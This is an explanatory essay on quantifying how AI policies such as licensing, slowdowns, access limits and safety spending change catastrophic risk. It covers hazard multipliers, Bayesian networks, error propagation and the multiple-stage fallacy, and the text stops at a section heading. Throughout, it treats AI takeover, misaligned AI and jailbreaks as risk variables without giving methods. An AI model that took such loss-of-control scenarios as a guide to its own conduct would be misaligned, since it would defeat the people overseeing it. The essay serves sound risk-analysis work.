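# Estimating how AI policies change catastrophic risk through speed, competition, misuse and safety spending

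## Estimating a policy's effect on AI risk directly or through channels

Governments can try to make an AI catastrophe less likely through policies such as licensing the most capable models, slowing their development, restricting who may use them and paying for safety research. To choose among these policies, a government needs some idea of how much each would change the risk. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate this from, so the numbers come from expert judgment, which analysts can gather in two ways.

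A *holistic estimate* is a direct judgment of how much a policy changes the probability of catastrophe. In a *decomposed estimate*, experts instead judge how the policy affects several *channels*, the intermediate variables through which it changes risk, such as the speed of AI development or spending on safety. An explicit rule, the *risk model*, then turns the channel values into a probability. Both methods use *elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts, and compare risk under the policy with a *baseline*, the risk without it.

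### Asking for the answer directly

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gathered holistic estimates from 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons in between. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years, in two scenarios. In the baseline, governments and companies carried on as before, without new AI-specific safeguards. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The mean probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5 percent in the baseline to 12 percent with these efforts. For misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend,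 it fell by 8 points to 9 percent.

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the policy behind those drops short, because they feared anchoring people on figures that meant little to them. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policy packages. A narrower question about specific safeguards avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity of the yearly risk that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median forecast was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic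 DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

That question is much better because everyone knows which measures they are judging. But the answer still doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the jailbreak protections and how much from the screening, or why.

A probability that isn't tied to a policy is even less useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says a forecast of a 20 percent chance gives a decision-maker little idea whether a particular action would change it, and recommends conditional questions instead. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such figures altogether. If it is right about direct estimates, decomposed estimates may have the same problem, since most of their parts are also expert judgments.

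### Two judgments in place of one

Estimating a policy's effect through a channel requires two judgments. The first is how much the policy changes the channel, for example whether a licensing law would delay the next generation of models by two months, twelve months or not at all. The second is how much that change affects risk, for example how much, if at all, a six-month delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

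The first is mostly a question about institutions, and the answer depends on details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework under which a US government body, CAISI, must evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. Someone who knows how regulators work can assess that without any view on whether AI might escape human control.

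The second judgment has had less attention. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* observes that researchers have put much effort into estimating when advanced AI will arrive, but apparently much less into how the arrival date affects the risk. For safety spending, the economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger, a quantity known as *safety productivity*.

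Separating the judgments also lets a lawyer make the first and a machine-learning researcher the second, so neither has to be an expert in both. This helps because few people have that range. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, reports a shortage of people with expertise in both AI development and the areas where AI might do harm. Someone must still choose the risk model that combines the two answers, and perhaps neither of them is qualified to do that.

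### Hazards, multipliers and response curves

Most risk models in this field use a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added over time and across causes. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. A total hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), which here is about 11 percent.

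A *multiplier* is the factor by which a channel scales the hazard; a multiplier below 1 means less risk. Applying it to the hazard rather than the probability keeps the probability from exceeding 100 percent. Suppose the baseline probability is 75 percent and a policy gives a multiplier of 1.5. Multiplying the probability by 1.5 gives an impossible 112.5 percent. Multiplying the hazard by 1.5 raises it from 1.39 to 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of 87.5 percent.

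Holistic estimates can also be converted into multipliers. The fall from 21.5 to 12 percent in the Delphi study corresponds to a hazard multiplier of about 0.53, and the fall from about 17 to 9 percent for misalignment corresponds to about 0.51. The two risks therefore respond about equally to policy when measured in hazards, although the first seemed to respond more in percentage points. These figures are rough because they start from averages over many experts. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger risks may have fallen further simply because they had more room to fall.

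A *response curve* describes how risk changes as one channel variable changes, with the others held fixed. Experts can estimate the curve point by point. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they consider several levels of AI capability and, for each level, give a best guess and a confidence interval for the risk model's parameters, such as how often malicious actors make an attempt. A multiplier is the hazard on the curve at the channel's value with the policy, divided by the hazard at its value without the policy.

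Theory can also supply a curve, but its numbers need a source. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the *takeoff*, the period between AI that automates AI research or coding and AI that far exceeds human experts. In this model, a year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Gan fitted this multiplier to a holistic estimate of how much a policy would reduce risk, rather than measuring the effect of the channel itself. The estimate comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its illustrative example, a strict safety regime would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent.

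### Four channels, each of which can cut both ways

Four channels recur in the literature: development speed, the number of frontier actors and the racing between them, access to dangerous capabilities, and safety spending. It is not obvious whether an increase in any one of them would raise or lower catastrophic risk.

Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. State hazard grows with time, while step hazard grows with the amount of capability gained. Spreading the same gains over a longer period therefore adds state hazard without changing step hazard, so delay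 reduces total risk only if what researchers learn in the meantime outweighs the added state hazard. Another objection to slowing down, which AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* takes from the writer Scott Alexander, is that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States while competitors elsewhere went ahead.

A *frontier actor* is a company or state able to train models close to the most capable ones, though each source sets its own cut-off. In Gan's model of the race between labs, adding labs makes each one race harder. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better chance at the commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it adds. This favors having few actors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that consolidation can improve welfare, but only in some environments. The danger of concentrated power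 counts against consolidation. The Delphi panel gave AI-driven centralization of power an 18 percent chance of catastrophic harm in the baseline scenario, and a policy that cuts the number of companies from six to two does not reduce that risk.

Access to dangerous capabilities means who can get an AI system to help with, say, a biological weapon. The biorisk forecasts above give two points on a response curve for this channel, with wide access to virus synthesis roughly quadrupling the median estimate of epidemic risk. Keeping knowledge inside the labs may not always be safer, however, because secrecy preserves the incentive to race. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead and the race would slow to the pace the labs would choose jointly. Real publication falls well short of that ideal, as Gan says, since it comes late, leaves things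 out and reaches foreign rivals. The argument is therefore a weak case for publishing everything, but it is a reason to check whether each policy raises or lowers risk.

Of the four channels, safety spending seems the most likely to reduce risk, but much safety research also makes models more capable. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would have companies devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of computing power on capability research. On that assumption, the safety requirement doubles the effective effort on capabilities. The policy may still be very good, but an estimate that counted the extra safety research and ignored the extra capability would overstate its benefit.

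### An invented example: a licensing law

Suppose a country considers a law requiring a license to train or release a frontier model. Real proposals resemble this law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, discusses risk assessments, pre-approvals and "release gate regulation". All the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

The baseline hazards over the period of interest are 0.20 for an AI takeover, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and 0.05 for catastrophic misuse by people. The total is 0.25, and 1 − e^(−0.25) gives a baseline risk of 22.1 percent. Experts then judge that the law would have these effects:

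| Channel | Effect of the law | Hazard affected | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development speed | Slower development | Takeover | 0.85 |
| Frontier actors | Fewer actors, less racing | Takeover | 0.9 |
| Safety spending | More safety research | Takeover | 0.8 |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | Tighter access | Misuse | 0.7 |

The takeover hazard becomes 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.122, and the misuse hazard becomes 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.035. The total is 0.157, which corresponds to a risk of 14.6 percent. The law lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 7.5 percentage points.

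A panel could have estimated 14.6 percent directly, in a minute, but the longer route also shows how much each channel contributes. Without the extra safety research, the risk under the law would be 17.1 percent. Without the tighter access, it would be 15.8 percent. Access has the strongest multiplier in the table, 0.7, but contributes only half as much as safety research because it acts on the smaller hazard. The longer route also helps locate disagreements. If a critic thinks that slowing down would give the lead to a more reckless rival, and so sets the speed multiplier at 1.15 instead of the panel's 0.85, the risk under the law rises to 18.2 percent. The critic and the panel still agree that the law helps, and they can see that they disagree about the speed multiplier.

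The example also shows how much the method relies on unverified assumptions. Each multiplier combines the two judgments into one figure. Multiplying the three takeover figures assumes that each effect is separate from the others, which is doubtful if slower development helps mainly by allowing more safety research. Each additional factor is also another estimate that could be wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

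Breaking a hard judgment into easier ones is much older than AI policy. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) traces the practice to a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin recommended listing the reasons for and against a decision in two columns, because people never have them all in mind at once. The modern version is part of decision analysis, the discipline of structuring choices under uncertainty. Howard Raiffa, who helped found the field, described its spirit in his 1968 textbook as "divide and conquer", which meant splitting a complex problem into simpler ones, thinking those through, and joining the results with "logical glue".

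Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, quote that passage and give reasons to expect decomposition to produce more accurate answers. People can consider more factors, a computer can combine the parts, and errors in the parts should tend to cancel out. The last reason is a conjecture, and much of the argument depends on it. The CIA chapter stresses another benefit, an "audit trail" showing how the analyst arrived at a judgment, though a poor judgment can have one too.

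Raiffa (2002), in the memoir *Decision Analysis*, recalls collecting probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists at companies such as DuPont and Ford. The ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. The statistician Jimmy Savage answered the complaint that nobody should build a logical structure on such poor inputs by saying, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." But a direct, holistic estimate of an AI policy's effect is also a judgment, so it has the same weakness as an estimate built up through channels.

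People working on AI governance use a similar concept, which they call *intermediate goals*. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which asked specialists about 53 such goals in 2022, defines them as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Calling something an intermediate goal assumes the second judgment, that reaching it would lower the risk, and specialists have not found that judgment easy to make. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, at first struggled to identify goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. He later offered a dozen, tentatively, in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*.

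There is no record of AI catastrophes to show whether an estimate made through channels is closer to the truth than a direct one. The tests have to be indirect, such as experiments on questions with known answers, or forecasts of channels that people can later observe. Even if it were no more accurate, an estimate through channels could be useful if it showed a government which part of a law accounted for the change in risk. It could also do harm if the government trusted a number because it came from a neat multiplication, when it would have doubted the same number as a direct guess.

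## Combining the channel estimates, and how their errors add up

The licensing-law example used the simplest kind of risk model, which multiplies a few figures together. A more general method begins with a diagram of what causes what, which can show channels influencing one another and several risks sharing a cause. The diagram also helps an analyst work out how wrong the result could be when every input is somewhat wrong, which depends heavily on whether the inputs are wrong in the same direction.

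### From a diagram to a probability

A *causal graph* consists of points, or *nodes*, joined by arrows. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. A graph of the licensing law would have arrows from the law to the four channels, and from the channels to an AI takeover or to catastrophic misuse. The arrows must not form a loop, but an AI accident can bring about a law that then changes the chance of the next accident, so the modeler has to treat the earlier and later accidents as separate nodes.

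A *Bayesian network* adds a table of probabilities to each node, with a row for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Suppose a chain has three nodes, which are the law, a long delay in development, and a takeover. Again with invented numbers, a long delay has a 60 percent chance with the law and a 10 percent chance without it. A takeover has a 12 percent chance after a long delay and an 18 percent chance otherwise. The probability of a takeover is then 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.18, or 14.4 percent, with the law and 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.18, or 17.4 percent, without it. In larger networks too, the probability of one complete course of events is the product of one entry from each node's table. The probability of catastrophe is the sum of these products over all the courses of events that end in catastrophe.

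To evaluate a policy, the analyst sets the policy node to a chosen value and deletes any arrows that lead into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the mathematics of this step, which he called an *intervention*. Valentin Meyer's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) includes the textbook example of a lawn sprinkler. It rains 20 percent of the time. The sprinkler runs 40 percent of the time when it is dry, but only 1 percent of the time when it rains. Seeing the sprinkler running therefore lowers the estimated chance of rain to 0.6 percent, but turning it on leaves the estimate at 20 percent, because doing so reveals nothing about the weather.

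The same distinction applies to AI laws, because governments may pass them in response to danger. Countries with strict laws could then have more accidents than countries without them, even if the laws work. A model based only on this association would make the laws look harmful.

### Graphs of AI risk

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presents an early graph of this kind. The graph combines fault trees, which break a failure into the events that could jointly produce it, with influence diagrams, and includes interventions that could prevent the catastrophe.

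The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by David Manheim and colleagues, covered more of the debate. As its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes, the team attempted to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate to each other. They reviewed the literature, talked to experts and put the map into software that accepts probability estimates. One part of the map came from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the ones before. His original estimate was about a 5 percent risk of existential catastrophe by 2070. MTAIR combined this "inside view" with "outside views", such as forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

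Meyer estimates in the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that formalizing a single argument took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, and that updating a model meant rebuilding most of it. His own system, AMTAIR, automates this with a language model, which turns a text into a graph in a first pass and fills in the probabilities in a second. Meyer separated the two passes after early attempts in which half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backward, and different runs gave different graphs. For Carlsmith's argument, the system produced a graph with 23 nodes and 29 arrows.

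Two people also drew graphs and assigned probabilities by hand for a paper on how near-term AI could add to existential risk. Their graphs were nearly identical, but their probabilities for the same relationship differed by as much as 30 percentage points. This was partly because of the paper's wording, such as its claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which Meyer thinks reasonable readers could turn into anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The test was very small, with only two readers and one paper. The readers' agreement on the graphs also shows only that the structure was clear in the paper, not that it was correct.

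Meyer's example policy is mandatory safety certification before an AI system can be deployed. In the baseline network, developers have a 70 percent chance of deploying a misaligned system. Meyer supposes, by analogy with regulation in other fields, that certification would be 80 to 90 percent effective. He lowers that chance to between 10 and 20 percent, and existential risk falls from about 5 percent to about 1.2 percent.

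He presents this as an illustration, and the network adds very little to it. Nothing else in the graph changes, so the risk falls roughly in proportion to the chance of deployment, and the answer just restates the guessed effectiveness. The guess is also ambiguous. If it means that certification would stop 80 to 90 percent of the deployments that would otherwise happen, the 70 percent chance of deployment would fall to between 7 and 14 percent, and the risk to between 0.5 and 1 percent. A serious evaluation would also have to cover whether certification slows developers down, sends them abroad or favors the largest companies, and each of these effects would need its own arrow in the graph.

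### What an explicit structure makes visible

A finished model is often most useful for *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing one input at a time within its plausible range to see how much the answer moves. Suppose each multiplier in the licensing-law example could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.39 times the experts' best guess. Varying the speed multiplier over that range gives a risk under the law of between 11.6 and 18.5 percent, while varying the access multiplier gives a range of only 13.7 to 15.7 percent. If the government can pay for one more study, it should probably be on one of the three channels that affect takeover.

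Estimating each input separately also shows where people disagree. The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts. Respondents assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 percent risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, or 29.6 percent using only the experts' answers.

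The largest difference is over whether a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity permanently. The average was 57 percent for all respondents and 76 percent for the experts. Giving the experts the whole group's figure for this step would lower their result to 22.2 percent, closing about two thirds of the gap, so the author somewhat overstates the step's effect in saying it accounts for almost all of the gap. Still, people who compared only the two totals would not know to discuss containment.

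An explicit structure helps analysts see which numbers to revise when new evidence arrives. If the licensing law passes and delays new models by one month instead of an expected six, they can revise the speed multiplier and leave the access multiplier alone. Analysts can also look for the evidence that would matter most. Meyer describes work by McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, who asked experts which early events would most change their estimates of extinction risk. One such event was an "administrative disempowerment" caused by AI before 2030. If it happened, the experts' estimate would nearly double, while its absence would lower the estimate only a little. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports that the resulting questions had nine times the information value of standard questions on forecasting platforms.

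Readers can also check the arithmetic and find mistakes that would be impossible to find in someone's holistic estimate. For example, Meyer's table for the lawn gives 0.322 as the probability that the grass is wet, but the table's inputs show that this is the probability that the sprinkler is running.

None of this shows that the answers are more accurate. Meyer expects formal models to improve how groups reason about AI policy, but acknowledges in the *Discussion* chapter that empirical validation is still to come.

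### Whether the numbers can justify a policy

Even if a calculation is easy to check, there may be no good reason to accept the numbers it uses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster has only three ways to provide one.

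One way to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction is to look at similar past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case is similar enough. Another is to use a well-supported theory. This works for asteroids, because physics and the record of small impacts together indicate how often large ones occur, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the experienced forecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

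Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Detecting the difference would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. They would accept forecasts of nearer and better-defined milestones, and policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk.

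Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful either. He agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also be helpful if it is high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, but that is a political principle, and it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

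Decomposition answers about half of the objection. The first judgment, how much a policy changes a channel, can draw on past cases. Governments have licensed drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and a forecast of how long a licensing law will delay new models can be checked within a few years. The second judgment, how much the channel changes the risk, is nearly as hard to justify as the holistic estimate it replaces. Someone who rejects that judgment has no reason to accept an estimate that multiplies the two.

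Multipliers are somewhat useful to people who disagree about the size of the risk. In the licensing-law example, the three takeover multipliers have a product of 0.612 whether the baseline takeover hazard is 0.2 or 0.002. People who disagree about the baseline could therefore agree that the law would cut the takeover hazard by about two fifths. They would still disagree about how much it would lower the total risk, which falls by 7.5 percentage points with the larger hazard and 1.5 with the smaller one. Nearly all of the smaller reduction comes from tighter access.

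The baseline can also be hard to define. Another commenter pointed out that companies make their systems more controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what AI development without any effort to reduce the risk would look like. A policy evaluation can avoid the worst of this problem by comparing the law with what would probably happen without it, including the companies' own safety work. But the experts need a shared description of that alternative before they give any numbers.

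In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the planners consider the uncertainty too deep to assign probabilities, so they choose scenarios that are as varied as possible instead of the most likely ones. This is sensible when a government wants to be ready for many emergencies at once, but less helpful when it must choose between two laws that would each work best in a different scenario.

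### How errors in the parts combine

Even justified estimates have errors, and multiplying estimates combines their errors. These errors are easiest to measure on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. Suppose each of the three takeover multipliers has a log-error (the standard deviation of its natural logarithm) of 0.2. The true value is then within a factor of about 1.22 of the estimate roughly two thirds of the time. For the speed multiplier, estimated at 0.85, that range is 0.70 to 1.04, so the experts are not sure that slower development helps.

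If the three errors are independent, they tend to partly offset each other, and the log-error of the product is 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35. If they are fully correlated, so that all three estimates are always wrong in the same direction and by the same amount, the log-error is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. If n multipliers each have a log-error of σ and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the log-error of the product is σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). The table shows the results for the law, assuming normally distributed errors on the log scale and a fixed misuse hazard of 0.035.

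| Correlation between errors | 90 percent range for the takeover multiplier | Chance that the law raises the takeover hazard | 90 percent range for total risk under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 to 1.08 | 8 percent | 10 to 22 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.27 to 1.37 | 16 percent | 9 to 27 percent |
| 1 | 0.23 to 1.64 | 21 percent | 8 to 30 percent |

The central estimate is 0.612 in every row. Readers given only this figure could not distinguish a law with about a one-in-twelve chance of increasing the danger of takeover from one with about a one-in-five chance.

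Errors in the channel estimates are likely to be correlated. A panel that is too optimistic about regulators will probably overestimate how much the law slows development, how much it reduces racing and how much safety research it produces. Assigning a different expert to each channel helps only if the experts don't share the same optimism. Errors can also be negatively correlated. An expert who settles on a total first and then divides it among the channels will make one multiplier too strong whenever another is too weak, so the result may look precise even though it is still a holistic estimate.

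Meyer suggests two remedies in *Discussion*. The modeler can add the shared cause, which here might be the regulator's competence, to the graph as its own node. If the correlation is unknown, the modeler can calculate the answer under several assumptions about it, as in the table. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) still lists structured ways to carry uncertainty through a risk assessment as a task for future research. It describes methods for failures that are correlated across several AI systems as the most important need.

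By the same algebra, the product of the three multipliers is more precise than a direct judgment of the takeover multiplier only if the direct judgment has a log-error above 0.35, or above 0.6 if the errors in the parts are fully correlated. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon's conjecture that errors in the parts tend to cancel out is only partly reassuring, because cancellation slows the growth of the error but, with independent errors, still leaves the product less certain than any of its parts. Decomposition helps when the parts are much easier to judge than the whole, which experiments can test.

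Uncertainty also raises the average takeover multiplier above the central estimate of 0.612, because an error that doubles the hazard adds more risk than an error that halves it removes. The average is 0.65 if the errors are independent and 0.73 if they are fully correlated. It is the right figure for the law's expected benefit, and it makes the law look somewhat less effective than the central estimate does.

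### Effects counted twice, and effects left out

The ranges in the table assume that the model has the right structure. If the model counts the same benefit twice, the whole range is shifted. Suppose that slower development helps only by giving safety researchers more time, and that the experts already accounted for that time when they chose the safety-research multiplier of 0.8. Dropping the speed multiplier of 0.85 raises the risk under the law from 14.6 to 16.4 percent, which removes about a quarter of the law's apparent benefit.

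A causal graph helps catch this mistake. The modeler draws an arrow from development speed to safety research and asks whether speed affects takeover in any other way. If it does not, the graph should have no direct arrow from speed to takeover. The experts should then estimate one multiplier for all the safety research that would happen under the law, counting both the extra money and the extra time.

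Channels can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Money for safety research may achieve little if the next model arrives before the researchers finish. In that case, a slowdown and extra spending would reduce risk more when combined, and their joint multiplier would be below 0.68, the product of their separate multipliers. If it were 0.6, the risk under the law would be 13.3 percent. The two could also be substitutes, because a well-funded field might finish its work in time without a slowdown. If the joint multiplier were 0.75, the risk would be 15.6 percent.

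Experts can estimate such joint effects, but the number of questions grows quickly with the number of channels. Four channels form six pairs. In a full Bayesian network, a node with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Most modelers therefore have to assume that many interactions are unimportant, and they should say which ones.

Omitted channels are harder to deal with because no one has estimated them. The licensing-law example, for instance, leaves out the possibility that having fewer companies makes a concentration of power more likely. But we can calculate how large an omitted harm would have to be to cancel the law's benefit. The law lowers the total hazard from 0.25 to 0.157, so the harm would have to add about 0.093, nearly half of the baseline takeover hazard. A little extra paperwork would not add that much, but a reckless foreign program that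 gained the lead because of the law might.

Meyer also suggests running the same policy through several graphs, each taken from a different expert's argument. If the policy lowers the risk in one graph and raises it in another, the choice depends on which expert is right about the structure. Of the methods discussed here, this one protects best against structural error, although it fails if all the experts overlook the same channel. Each graph would have taken hundreds of hours to build by hand, which is the strongest argument for automating the work.

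### The multiple-stage fallacy

Another objection to decomposition is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

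Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, gives three reasons why such products come out too low. Most importantly, each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, and people find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. If Trump has already won four stages, for example, Silver was wrong about his appeal. People also forget other possible routes to the outcome. According to the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never faced the sixth stage as Silver had imagined it. Finally, people prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones. Someone who won't go above 90 percent for any step will give ten near-certain steps a combined probability of at most 35 percent.

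Some replies defend the method itself. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, and the errors Yudkowsky describes come from poor inputs and missing routes. One commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had already revised his model after a discussion with readers, removing steps that were very likely to succeed and reducing the probability he gave to unlisted failures. Both corrections are sensible for any such estimate.

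Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders faced the same criticism over *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which multiplies seven factors. They reply that their probabilities are conditional. For instance, they assume that a world on track for such AI is building chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and is also at greater risk of war and disruptive regulation. They also applied the same seven factors to the year 2100 and got about 41 percent. This shows that the method does not force every answer toward zero, but they may still not have adjusted the 2043 probabilities far enough.

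The survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* also asked respondents for the overall risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the steps. For the experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. The direct estimates were higher, as Yudkowsky would expect, but nobody knows the true risk, so they may be too high.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many routes to an outcome, any one of which would be enough, makes the outcome look almost certain. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A risk model that adds up many small hazards can overestimate the baseline in this way.

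For policy evaluation, the more serious danger is that a long list of channels makes a policy look too good. Experts may be as reluctant to say that a law has no effect on a channel as to say that a step is certain. A supporter of the law can easily list ten ways it might help. If experts give each of these channels a modest multiplier of 0.9, the estimated hazard falls by 65 percent, even though nobody has identified a large benefit. Unlike probabilities, multipliers can be greater than 1, so harmful channels can offset helpful ones, but only if someone includes them.

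### Distributions in place of single numbers

Most of the estimates above multiply a single best guess for each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* instead uses the whole spread of respondents' answers. The method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to study why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilizations. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplies the six answers and repeats this 5,000 times, recording each result.

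Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3 percent, although the product of the average answers was 18.7 percent. This is because the answers are multiplied, so later high answers cannot undo the effect of a low one. For example, four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent would not change that. About 5 percent of the simulations gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The geometric mean, which averages the results on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6 percent, and the author offers this as the best estimate of the risk.

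The pattern held in several checks. With only the experts' answers, or with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35 to 40 percent of the simulated risks were below 3 percent. Merging the six steps into four made very low risks somewhat less common but hardly changed the geometric mean.

The 1.6 percent figure is nevertheless misleading as a probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 0.1 percent or 30 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then about 15 percent, while the geometric mean is 1.7 percent. The simulation shows a similar gap, as the author puts the ordinary average of the simulated risks at roughly 15 percent, close to the 18.7 percent from simple multiplication. A government weighing expected losses should use the ordinary average, so the method does not "dissolve" much of the risk.

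The spread is still useful for deciding what to research. If the risk is probably small but could be very large, finding out which may be very useful before a government commits to an expensive policy. In the simulations, the answer about containment was one of the best indicators of whether the risk was low or high, and the author recommends more research on it. The distribution of a policy's effects can be similarly useful, because it distinguishes a law that would probably do nothing but might prevent a very large risk from one that reliably brings a small benefit, even if both have the same average effect.

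The author acknowledges that the survey measures what people interested in AI risk believe, and that some of them understood terms such as "alignment" differently. The method is also "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Independent draws combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment, producing a set of beliefs that perhaps nobody holds. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, keeping each person's answers together would make very high risks more common and raise the average.

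The caveat about structure is even more important. The literature review found only one model that laid out the steps with probabilities, Carlsmith's, and ten reviews of it that gave their own numbers. The literature review points out that this model considers a single AGI, but people who can contain one may not be able to contain the next. If twenty systems each carried an independent 3 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 46 percent.

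## Formal models of speed, racing and safety research

When experts judge how fewer companies or slower development would change the risk, they rely on assumptions about how developers behave and where the danger comes from. A formal model expresses such assumptions as equations, so that anyone can calculate the resulting response curve. Existing models of racing, speed and safety research give results that differ more than one might expect, sometimes even on whether a change helps or harms. The differences usually come from assumptions that a panel of experts could make without noticing.

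### A race in which the winner's precautions decide the outcome

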